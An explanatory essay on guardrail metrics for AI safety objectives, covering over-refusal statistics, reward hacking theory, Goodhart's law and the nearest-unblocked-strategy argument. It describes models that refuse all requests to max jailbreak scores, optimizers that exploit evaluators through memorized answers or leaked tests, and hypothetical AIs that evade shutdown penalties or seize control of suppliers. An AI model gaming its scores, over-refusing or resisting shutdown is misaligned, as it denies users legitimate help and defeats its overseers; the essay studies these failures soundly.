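# Can added guardrail metrics rule out every degenerate solution to a safety objective?

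## Safety scores, degenerate solutions and guardrail metrics

AI developers measure safety with numerical scores. For instance, they test how well a language model withstands misuse by giving it a few hundred requests it should refuse and recording the share it refuses. These scores can help people compare finished models, but they can also be used as targets. An *automated alignment researcher*, an AI agent that proposes, trains and tests methods for making another model safer, reads the score of its last attempt, changes the method and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times.

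A score used this way is a *numeric objective*, a number that an optimizer is meant to raise. The optimizer may be such an agent, a training algorithm or a team of people. The designer wants a model that is safe and still useful but cannot measure that directly, so the objective is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in its place. A *degenerate solution* scores well on the objective while defeating its purpose. Designers usually respond by adding *guardrail metrics*, other measurements that a solution must not worsen while raising the objective. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much protection these metrics can give.

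### The model that refuses everything

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for example as a scene in a play, so that a model complies when it would have refused the plain request. A jailbreak benchmark is a collection of such prompts, and the natural score is the percentage that the model refuses. A model trained to refuse every message, including harmless ones, would score 100%. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper on training a model with feedback from another model, notes that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. The paper also describes a milder case from the same team's earlier work, in which crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after receiving an objectionable message it could remain evasive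 for the rest of the conversation.

The jailbreak score cannot reveal this shortcut, so the designer adds a second test made up of harmless requests and records the share that the model answers. A model that refuses everything also refuses harmless requests, a fault known as *over-refusal*. The share answered is a *counterweight*, a guardrail metric chosen because it worsens when the optimizer takes a particular shortcut. The figures below are invented.

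| Model (invented figures) | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 95% |
| Truly improved | 80% | 93% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |

Judged by jailbreak prompts alone, the useless model wins. The harmless requests expose it at once.

A guardrail metric that penalizes refusing harmless requests has its own degenerate solution, because a model that answers everything scores perfectly on it. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large-scale benchmark for over-refusal, therefore includes 600 toxic prompts alongside its 80,000 prompts for detecting needless refusals. If the harmless requests were all for soup recipes, a model could still pass by refusing only messages that contain words like "poison", even though some of those messages would come from worried parents. To prevent this, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and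 public safety, pairs each adversarial prompt with an innocent one on a similar topic or with similar keywords, so that a well-calibrated model refuses the first and answers the second.

Refusing every request is an extreme case, but milder over-refusal is common. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean that the two rankings agree exactly). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless questions close to the boundary with harmful ones. A correlation across models cannot show that safety training causes the refusals. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It compared reasoning models before and after applying existing safety methods, and found that the methods largely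 pushed the models toward over-refusal. The same problem appears when AI agents search for safety methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the methods that caused too many refusals of harmless requests far outscored the acceptable ones on two of three jailbreak benchmarks. Developers now track over-refusal as well as safety. Anthropic, for example, reports the over-refusal rate of Claude Opus 5 next to its rate of harmless responses to harmful requests.

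### Three ways to combine the numbers

Software companies used the term "guardrail metric" before AI safety researchers had much need for it. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice at Microsoft, where most teams computed hundreds of metrics for each online experiment but used only a handful to decide whether to release a feature. Guardrail metrics, such as page load time, were those that did not clearly indicate success but that the team did not want to harm significantly. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so teams accepted small losses and generally did not allow large ones. A requirement that a metric not worsen therefore comes with a tolerance that somebody has to set.

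An optimizer also needs a rule that combines the objective and the guardrail metrics into a single ranking. The simplest is a *gate*, a pass/fail test that disqualifies any solution that fails it, however well that solution scores on the objective. In the invented example, the designer might require a model to answer at least 90% of harmless requests, then rank the models that pass by how many jailbreak prompts they refuse.

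A weighted penalty instead subtracts something from the score for every loss on the guardrail metric:

score = (jailbreak prompts refused) − *w* × (fall in harmless requests answered)

Here the fall is relative to the untrained model, and *w* is a weight that the designer picks. Whether the penalty works depends on this weight. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve (a system in which a language model rewrites programs to raise a score), warns that the system may find that it gets a higher total by ignoring a constraint and accepting the penalty. The guide first recommends a much larger weight. If the behaviour persists, it advises telling the system that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score, which amounts to replacing the penalty with a gate.

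The remaining option is to take the geometric mean of the two numbers, which is the square root of their product. An ordinary average lets a high value on one measure fully offset a low value on the other, but a geometric mean is zero if either value is zero. The United Nations adopted the geometric mean for the Human Development Index for a related reason. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the older arithmetic mean treated income, education and life expectancy as perfect substitutes.

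| Model (invented figures) | Gate at 90% | Penalty, *w* = 0.2 | Penalty, *w* = 1 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Truly improved | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Refuses everything | disqualified | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.2 the useless model still wins, narrowly. The other three columns put the truly improved model on top.

Less extreme cases are harder to catch. A fourth invented model refuses 99% of jailbreak prompts and answers 80% of harmless requests, figures close to those of the Qwen 3.5 family. The gate disqualifies it, but its geometric mean is 0.89, higher than the truly improved model's 0.86, and the penalty also ranks it higher until the weight reaches about 1.5. Penalties and means let an optimizer trade helpfulness for refusals at a rate the designer has set, perhaps without noticing. A gate limits this trade but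 doesn't penalize losses above its threshold. A model that drops from answering 95% of harmless requests to 90% loses no points, so a hard search may well push helpfulness all the way down to the threshold.

The same problem can be harder to see in less familiar formulas. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines the two refusal rates into an F1 score, a standard way of balancing missed cases against false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything has an F1 of about 0.67. The untrained model in the table would get 0.55, so an optimizer that started there could raise the score by making the model refuse everything.

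Measurement noise also makes gates less strict. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the web version of the study of AI agents mentioned above, Chen, Wen and Kirchner combine two of these rules. They take a geometric mean over several safety benchmarks and add a gate on general abilities such as mathematics. Their gate rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval is entirely below the original model's. This is a sensible precaution against rejecting good methods by chance, but if a designer applied the rule to a test of 100 harmless requests, a fall from 95 answered to 85 would pass because the two intervals would overlap, though a larger test would catch it.

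Better formulas and larger tests improve the use of existing guardrail metrics, but they can't detect a decline in an *unmeasured dimension*, an aspect of quality that matters to the designer but that neither the objective nor any guardrail metric measures. A model could do well on both columns of the first table while getting worse at Swahili or more willing to flatter, and no way of combining the two columns would show it.

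### Two versions of the question

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark in a 1975 article on monetary policy. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Optimising a measure favours whatever raises it, including things that do nothing for the goal or damage it.

How much damage follows depends partly on *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard and how long a search pushes on the score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a sense of scale. A gentle way to optimize is to sample several answers from a model and keep the one that the proxy rates highest. Doing this with only four answers gave a significant boost to human preferences in one of the company's projects. In others, such as summarization, training could typically push much further before the true objective began to fall.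 To match that amount of optimization by sampling alone, one would have to pick the best of roughly 60,000 answers. The same proxy can therefore be a good guide for a light search and a bad one for a heavy search. (Later writers have split the law into four variants, and these differ in whether another metric would help.)

The claim that guardrail metrics work can be universal or statistical. The universal claim is that, for a given objective and list of guardrail metrics, no possible solution scores well, passes every guardrail and still defeats the objective's purpose. A single counterexample refutes it, even one that no search would ever find. The statistical claim is that the guardrails catch most of the degenerate solutions that a given optimizer finds with a given search budget. Settling it requires counting how many they catch. It may hold for an agent that tries 100 methods and fail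 for one that tries 100,000.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected score on the true objective. The paper considers an agent that follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions that may include some randomness. If the agent can adopt any policy, almost no proxy is unhackable. The only exceptions are a score that never changes and a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does.

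Each score is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. Whenever the directions for the proxy and the true objective differ, some change in those frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, and an agent free to adopt any policy can make that change.

On a finite list of policies, the harmful move may not be available. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case there are always unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor copies of the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the visit frequencies of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. The result guarantees only that some safe proxy exists for the list, not that a designer's benchmark is one.

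The statistical claim also needs care because a high catch rate does not establish how often the selected solution is degenerate, which is what matters in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a search tries 1,000 methods, 100 of them are degenerate, and the guardrails stop 95 of those. The designer will pick the remaining method with the highest score, and degenerate solutions tend to score high, so one of the five that got through could easily be chosen.

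One view is that no list of guardrail metrics can be complete, because quality has too many unmeasured dimensions and because an optimizer blocked from one exploit tends to move to the most similar one still available. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern for penalties added to an AI's goals. A second view is that the shortcuts an optimizer actually finds are few and mostly foreseeable, so a few well-chosen guardrail metrics will catch most of them. A third proposal is to replace the list of harms with an *impact measure*, a general penalty on how much an agent changes its surroundings, which is meant to prevent side effects nobody thought to list.

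## The case that no list of guardrails can be complete

### Blocking one exploit at a time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the nearest unblocked strategy on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of AI alignment. Suppose a search selects X, the option with the highest score, but the designer dislikes X and adds a penalty P to exclude everything like it. The search then selects the best option that P doesn't cover. This is often X′, which differs from X just enough to avoid the penalty, because whatever gave X its high score usually gives X′ a high score too.

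Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. While it is weak, it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Once it can consider drugs, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that by 100 points. It switches to cocaine, and when they add the other prohibited drugs, it starts inventing one that isn't on the list. They penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then plans to pay humans to do it. They penalize all involuntary drugging, and it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After they penalize that too, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the list looks finished. But the AI keeps getting more capable, and by the time it finds a way to make brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates, the programmers can no longer edit its goals.

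Each patch in this story works until the AI can consider more options. The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose abilities keep growing. A fixed agent with a fixed search budget may run out of exploits it can find.

The pattern also depends on the domain. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can inspect the other eight and confirm that none is strategically equivalent, so there is no need for an endless list of patches. Chess has far too many positions to inspect, but its rules define a win exactly, so a good program needs no list of bad positions. The problem arises when there are too many options to check and the designer has no exact definition of success. A search over training methods for a "safe and useful" model meets both conditions. So does much of commercial law, where a ban on a profitable scheme often leads people to a similar scheme that barely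 complies.

Yudkowsky calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes only recreate it somewhere else. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives two reasons why this might happen. The first is that some steps, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. If programmers penalize an AI for disabling its shutdown button, its next-best plan may be to reboot after shutting down, or to build another program that continues its work. The second is that human values take a great deal of information to specify. A designer who uses smiling as a proxy for happiness may get a proposal to pin people's lips into a smile. If the designer replaces smiles with pleasure in the brain, the AI may propose giving people heroin. Getting one aspect of the goal right doesn't ensure that the others are right.

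A problem that resists patching can still have a solution. Early AI researchers tried to capture everyday inference with logical rules, such as "if the burglar alarm sounds, there is a burglar". Earthquakes also set off alarms, so the rules needed exceptions, and the exceptions multiplied. Causal models, which represent how burglars and earthquakes each set off alarms, later handled such cases compactly. A list of guardrails that keeps growing may therefore mean that its designers are describing the problem in the wrong way. Yudkowsky would prefer to let an AI choose only from approved kinds of strategy, instead of from everything not yet banned. He also expects patches that worked at one level of capability to fail at a much higher one.

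In the comments on Arbital, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul replied that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes something and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design looks doomed from the start. Yet Chen, Wen and Kirchner used roughly this design when they had AI agents search for safety methods by optimizing a numeric objective with guardrail metrics. The worst outcomes in Yudkowsky's story don't apply to that study, because its agents optimized a score for a limited time and did not permanently pursue a goal in the world, but the agents still tend toward the nearest exploit that the guardrails don't block.

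*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a version of the argument that measures the missing information in bits. In its model, a designer sends an agent a message about what the designer wants. The agent builds its objective from that message and then pursues it with full knowledge of its environment. However the designer writes the message, its length limits how much the objective can reflect the designer's preferences. A list of guardrail metrics is one such message. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the message is impractically long.

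Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, because serious damage takes competence. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Acting at random, it would probably fail to get any change accepted, but a superintelligent agent pursuing a flawed measure of outages and test results could do great harm. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Their result is therefore a warning about very capable agents, and it doesn't establish how often a search over a few hundred training methods will get past a good set of guardrails.

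### What happens to an attribute nobody measures

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observed more generally that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and identified the conditions under which it holds.

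Their model describes the state of the world by L attributes, and the designer's true utility U rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so the list of attribute values s must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. An optimizer therefore can't raise all the attributes forever. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the optimizer a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the optimizer raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

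Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmeasured attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have finished.

An attribute's minimum might be tolerable, so reaching it isn't necessarily a disaster. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad. Under this condition, for any utility level u, however low, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy ends with utility no higher than u if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* set, which here means a set that includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, pushing the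 world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Without this condition, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

Theorem 2 follows from looking at all feasible states with utility of at least u. By compactness, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimizer can lower an unmeasured attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. The new state has a higher proxy score than every state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, where utility is below u. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy will therefore also reach a state with utility below u.

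A small example shows the size of the effect. Take four attributes, s₁ to s₄, and let

U = −[exp(−s₁) + exp(−s₂) + exp(−s₃) + exp(−s₄)], with s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ ≤ 0.

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Raising an attribute that is already high adds little utility, while letting one fall very low reduces utility a great deal. The proxy is the same formula without s₄, the unmeasured attribute. If s₄ can fall as low as −b, the optimizer maximizes the proxy by lowering s₄ to −b and raising each of the other three attributes to b/3.

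| Unmeasured attribute | Each measured attribute | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| −1 | 0.33 | −2.1 | −4.9 |
| −3 | 1 | −1.1 | −21 |
| −5 | 1.67 | −0.6 | −149 |

The proxy improves in every row while true utility gets worse. All four attributes start in balance here, so true utility cannot rise. If instead the three measured attributes start at −1 and the unmeasured one at 3, true utility begins at about −8.2. Optimizing the proxy first raises true utility to −4, as the measured attributes recover, and then lowers it through the values in the table. A designer who checked the results early would have good reason to trust the proxy.

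Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more concrete example of the same problem. The designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put the first two into the proxy because these are easier to measure. Utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops. In the simulation, it eventually falls below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose.

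Adding the missing attribute to the proxy would solve the problem in the table, but adding others would hardly help. Suppose there are 100 attributes with the same kind of utility function, and the designer measures 99 of them. If the last one falls to −5, utility falls by about 143, compared with about 145 when three of four attributes were measured. Measuring the other 99 gives almost no protection here because the optimizer still reduces the unmeasured attribute as far as it can.

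### Gates and floors

These calculations assume that the optimizer maximizes everything it measures. With gates, it would maximize only the objective and keep the guardrail metrics at or above their thresholds. Suppose the optimizer maximizes s₁, gates require s₂ and s₃ to stay at 0 or higher, and nobody measures s₄. Every resource taken from s₄ now goes to s₁. If s₄ falls to −5, utility is about −150, slightly worse than before. The gates protect s₂ and s₃ but not s₄. The exchange in the proof of Theorem 1 still works because moving resources from s₄ to s₁ leaves every gate satisfied.

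The result changes more if the designer only requires acceptable values and maximizes nothing. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ each had to reach 0.1, an optimizer would need to lower s₄ only to −0.3, and utility would be about −4.06, hardly worse than at the start. Theorem 2 doesn't apply, because it requires a proxy that always rewards further improvement. But s₄ could still fall further, since a state with s₄ at −5 would also meet the thresholds. The outcome depends largely on whether the search stops at the first solution that passes and on how high the thresholds are. Raising all three to 1 would force s₄ down to −3 and lead to the same loss as in the third row.

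A moderate target can also reward extreme behaviour in an uncertain world. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should keep the number of widgets a factory makes, v, at 15 and receives a score of −(v − 15)². On average this score equals

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

Ordinary competent management can bring the average to 15. After that, the AI can still gain by reducing the variance, perhaps by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers, and in the extreme case by removing people who might interfere. That AI acts in the world and can keep making production steadier. An agent that tunes a model to pass a noisy benchmark has a similar but weaker incentive, since a method that beats the passing threshold by a wide margin passes more reliably than one that barely beats it. The agent may gain that extra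 margin by making something unmeasured worse.

Almost all of the loss in the table comes from how far the unmeasured attribute can fall. If its lowest possible value were −0.3, even the hardest optimization would leave utility at about −4.06. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the attribute can fall far enough, and the mathematical model doesn't specify what limits the fall in practice. For a language model, the limit might depend on how much training a method involves. A long training run could destroy the model's ability to use Swahili, while a short one might not be able to.

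The model also assumes that attributes compete for resources. This is plausible for a website that can show only a limited number of recommendations, and for refusals when an AI model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It is less plausible when the AI model gets better at telling them apart, since that can make it both safer and more helpful. Such an improvement can raise the score without lowering an unmeasured attribute, at least until improvements of this kind run out.

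### Changing the proxy along the way

If a fixed proxy eventually fails, designers might keep updating it, an approach Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined. In the worst case, updating doesn't help, because the optimizer might destroy a great deal of some unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one. The designer's only safe choice is then to switch the optimizer off immediately.

A better result is possible if the optimizer is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers unmeasured attributes only to raise measured ones and wastes nothing. At each update, the designer must also measure the J attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute. If the optimizer then changes the world slowly enough between updates, utility is guaranteed to rise until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive.

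In the four-attribute example, the sensitivity of an attribute is exp(−s), so the most neglected attributes are the most sensitive. With three attributes at −1 and the fourth at 3, the designer should measure the three neglected ones. When all four reach 0, utility is −4, the best possible value. The attributes are then equally sensitive and the guarantee ends, so the designer should stop the optimizer. If the designer kept optimizing the same proxy, utility would fall as the table shows.

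This gives some support to developers who add guardrail metrics only after seeing a problem. They don't need a complete list at the start if they can correct the list faster than the damage accumulates. The support is limited, because the designer in the model sees the state of every attribute at every update, including those outside the proxy, and knows how much each one matters. A designer who couldn't see the fourth attribute wouldn't know when to stop. (The paper also considers an optimizer that leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged, which removes the problem if anyone can build it.)

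Experiments with simulated agents suggest that repairs can sometimes be small. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a proxy reward written by a person and train an agent on it. For example, a traffic controller rewarded for raising average speed might block cars from entering the highway. The method collects preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one used previously. It uses these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrated. The agent then trains on the corrected proxy, and the cycle repeats.

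This approach took substantially fewer comparisons to reach good behaviour than learning a reward from scratch, on benchmarks known for reward hacking. One reason may be that a proxy can produce terrible behaviour even when it is wrong about only a few situations. The comparisons also cover whole sequences of behaviour, so a person could object to blocked cars without having listed "access to the highway" as something to measure.

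Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved a bound on how much performance a variant of their method loses while it learns. The proof covers small, discrete problems in which the true objective is a weighted sum of known features. The designer may be wrong about the weights, but must already have a complete list of the features that could matter. People who expect guardrails to stay incomplete doubt this assumption, so the proof can't settle the disagreement. The experiments do count in favour of repair.

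### Effort, tools and the number of dimensions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy leaves out at least one attribute. Economists have long studied why measures of people's work might also leave something out, and how employers should respond. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test.

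In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks. In one case, a homeowner hires a contractor, who can attend to things nobody can measure, such as courtesy and detail, or to measurable things, such as finishing on time. If the job is worthless when the unmeasurable things get no attention, the best contract of the kind the paper studies is a fixed wage with no bonus. Even a small bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all attention into that. A fixed wage works because the model assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it.

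Holmstrom and Milgrom thus recommend weaker incentives where a better measure isn't available. They also suggest restricting activities that compete for the worker's attention and putting measurable and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. For an AI search, the closest equivalent to a weaker incentive is less optimization pressure. But if teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, their analysis implies that rewarding test scores would help both, and the employer should offer stronger incentives. Whether an unmeasured dimension suffers therefore depends on whether it competes with the measured ones.

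Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them, with K smaller than N. Each dimension has a true importance *w*, and each evaluated dimension has a reward *r*. The agent acts as if its weights were

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for an evaluated dimension, and (1 − λ)*w* for any other.

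The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The rest comes from goals the agent has absorbed from its designer.

By Proposition 1, the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unevaluated dimension. If both the ideal and the actual effort are above zero, it puts in strictly less, and total quality falls short of the best possible. Every unevaluated dimension keeps only the fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while every evaluated one keeps more, so the agent shifts its fixed budget toward the evaluated dimensions.

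The proposition doesn't imply that the shortfall is large. Suppose there are ten equally important dimensions, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation rewards nine of them at their true weights. With λ = 0.1, effort on the tenth dimension is about 17% below the ideal, but total quality is only 0.05% lower. With λ = 0.9, effort on the tenth dimension is about 99% below the ideal, and total quality is 4% lower. A 4% loss may be acceptable. The loss would be unacceptable if the tenth dimension were as vital as the contractor's unmeasurable work, but the model treats total quality as a weighted sum, so abandoning one dimension can lower the total by no more than that dimension's share. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a single neglected attribute can outweigh all the others. This choice largely explains why the two papers reach different conclusions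 about severity.

Wang and Huang then argue that evaluation falls further behind as agents receive more tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and a way to run code. Each tool adds at least one dimension, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Pairs of tools can add more, because an agent might use both correctly but pass the wrong output from one to the other. If a fraction α of the pairs interact, an agent with T tools has at least

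N = T + αT(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality. Connecting a new tool takes a roughly constant amount of work, while testing it alongside every existing tool takes more work each time. Proposition 2 states that if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions covered, K/N, approaches zero.

Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact and the designer writes two metrics for every tool. With 5 tools, the formula gives 10 dimensions and the designer has 10 metrics, which could be enough to cover everything. With 10 tools, there are at least 32.5 dimensions on average and 20 metrics, so the metrics cover at most about 62% of the dimensions. With 100 tools, they cover at most about 8%.

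This count gives every dimension equal weight, so a mistake involving a calendar and a calculator counts the same as one involving a password manager and an email account. It also counts each metric as covering one dimension, although a single check can cover many. For example, a test of whether an agent changed any file outside its own folder would catch that kind of damage from any combination of tools. Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how an analyst divides up quality, and that effort on a measured dimension can benefit a closely related unmeasured one. They maintain that some underinvestment remains unless the relation is perfect.

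They also consider whether one evaluator could cover all the interactions by judging the agent's entire performance. They reject this because a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K would be 1. But in their own model the agent responds to one weighted sum, so a single score that gave every dimension its true weight would lead it to choose the ideal division of effort. Such an evaluator may be very hard to build, but the number of dimensions doesn't prove it impossible.

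Researchers could test the argument by giving the same model more tools and continuing to measure dimensions that its evaluation ignores. If the argument is right, those dimensions should get worse. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of ability, an agent would gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it. Adding metrics might then fail even when designers know what to measure. The conjecture is unproven and requires assumptions beyond those of Wang and Huang's two propositions.

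### How rarely a proxy is safe to raise

Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable proxies is the most direct theoretical support for the view that no list of guardrails can be complete. Their paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot's proxy counts only the attic, the robot will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would rather have the other two clean. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true score. Ignoring the kitchen is safe because it is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

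An incomplete list is good enough in this example, but its safety is fragile because it depends on how important the omitted items are. If the three rooms were worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that valued them equally would still be safe. If the kitchen were worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy would be unsafe because it would rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

Safety also disappears once the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom, with each room again worth 1 point. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1. A robot that randomly cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true score.

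Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning those whose score is within any fixed distance of the best, because that set contains a small region in which the policy can vary in every direction. The same reasoning applies to gates on average scores. If some policy clears all the thresholds with a margin, slightly altered versions of it clear them too, and those versions form such a region. Gates can remove the worst policies, but in this setting they can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable among the policies that remain.

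Tests in simulated environments have a related problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. Even for a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee that a safe proxy exists don't guarantee a safe and informative simulator. A guardrail metric that captures exactly the right thing could therefore still mislead designers if they measure it in a test environment that differs from the real one.

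These results cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Their definition of an unhackable proxy is also strict. A proxy fails if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is trivial and no search would ever find them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition clearly too restrictive, since it excludes nearly every proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, and argues that reward hacking should instead mean that the true reward falls below some threshold.

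Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts a disagreement even when the proxy gives a low score to something wonderful that training is very unlikely to produce, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. In 2022 they noted that developers had usually managed, with some care, to avoid reward hacking in practice. They suggest that future work could ignore small losses and weight each misjudged pair by the chance that a search would encounter it. That chance depends on the score, the optimizer and the optimizer's budget, but their theorem does not account for the optimizer or its budget.

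## The case that a few well-chosen counterweights are enough

### Cheap shortcuts

Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers every possible policy. Designers who rely on short lists of guardrails care only about the solutions that a search will actually reach, so their claim is statistical. In its strongest form, their argument is that a search finds easy shortcuts first and that there are few of them. A guardrail then only needs to make a shortcut score lower than real improvement, even if the shortcut remains possible.

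Some shortcuts are easy for an optimizer to find and carry out. Refusing everything is one, because the same response works for every prompt. A model can get worse in countless other ways, but most of them don't improve the score being optimized. Worse answers in Swahili, for example, do not by themselves raise a jailbreak score, so optimizing for that score does not push the model toward them. On this view, the number of unmeasured dimensions matters much less than the number that an optimizer can sacrifice to raise the score.

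Shortcuts that are easy to find also tend to be crude, so a modest penalty can make them score worse than honest improvement. In the invented example used to compare penalties and gates, refusing everything raises the jailbreak score by 60 points and lowers the share of harmless requests answered by 95 points. Honest improvement raises the score by 40 points and lowers the share by 2. With a weighted penalty on the drop in that share, the honest method scores higher once the weight exceeds 20/93, or about 0.22. If the search has found no honest improvement, the model that refuses everything only has to outscore the untrained model, and the weight must exceed 60/95, or about 0.63, to prevent that. The weight therefore has to be almost three times as large when no honest improvement is available, as may happen late in a long search.

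Google Cloud's advice to AlphaEvolve users comes close to this view in practice. Besides ignored penalties, it lists only two risks. The system may raise one easy part of a combined score and neglect the rest, or it may exploit the evaluator, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. The recommended checks are general. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably memorized the answer, and a time limit catches this whatever the answer is. Running a program twice on the same input exposes scores that depend on luck. The guide also recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model and testing the winning programs on data the search did not use. It gives no figures for how often these checks fail, so it is evidence only of what developers expect to go wrong.

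A broad counterweight can block many shortcuts at once. An optimizer could get a perfect jailbreak score by making the model refuse everything, give the same reply to every prompt, produce gibberish, or forget how to follow instructions after too much training. A test of general ability would catch all four, even if the designer had thought only of blanket refusal, because the model would fail ordinary questions in each case. A model could still pass that test if it kept its knowledge but withheld it elsewhere, for instance by refusing anything that sounds like chemistry outside an exam. A test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects would catch that.

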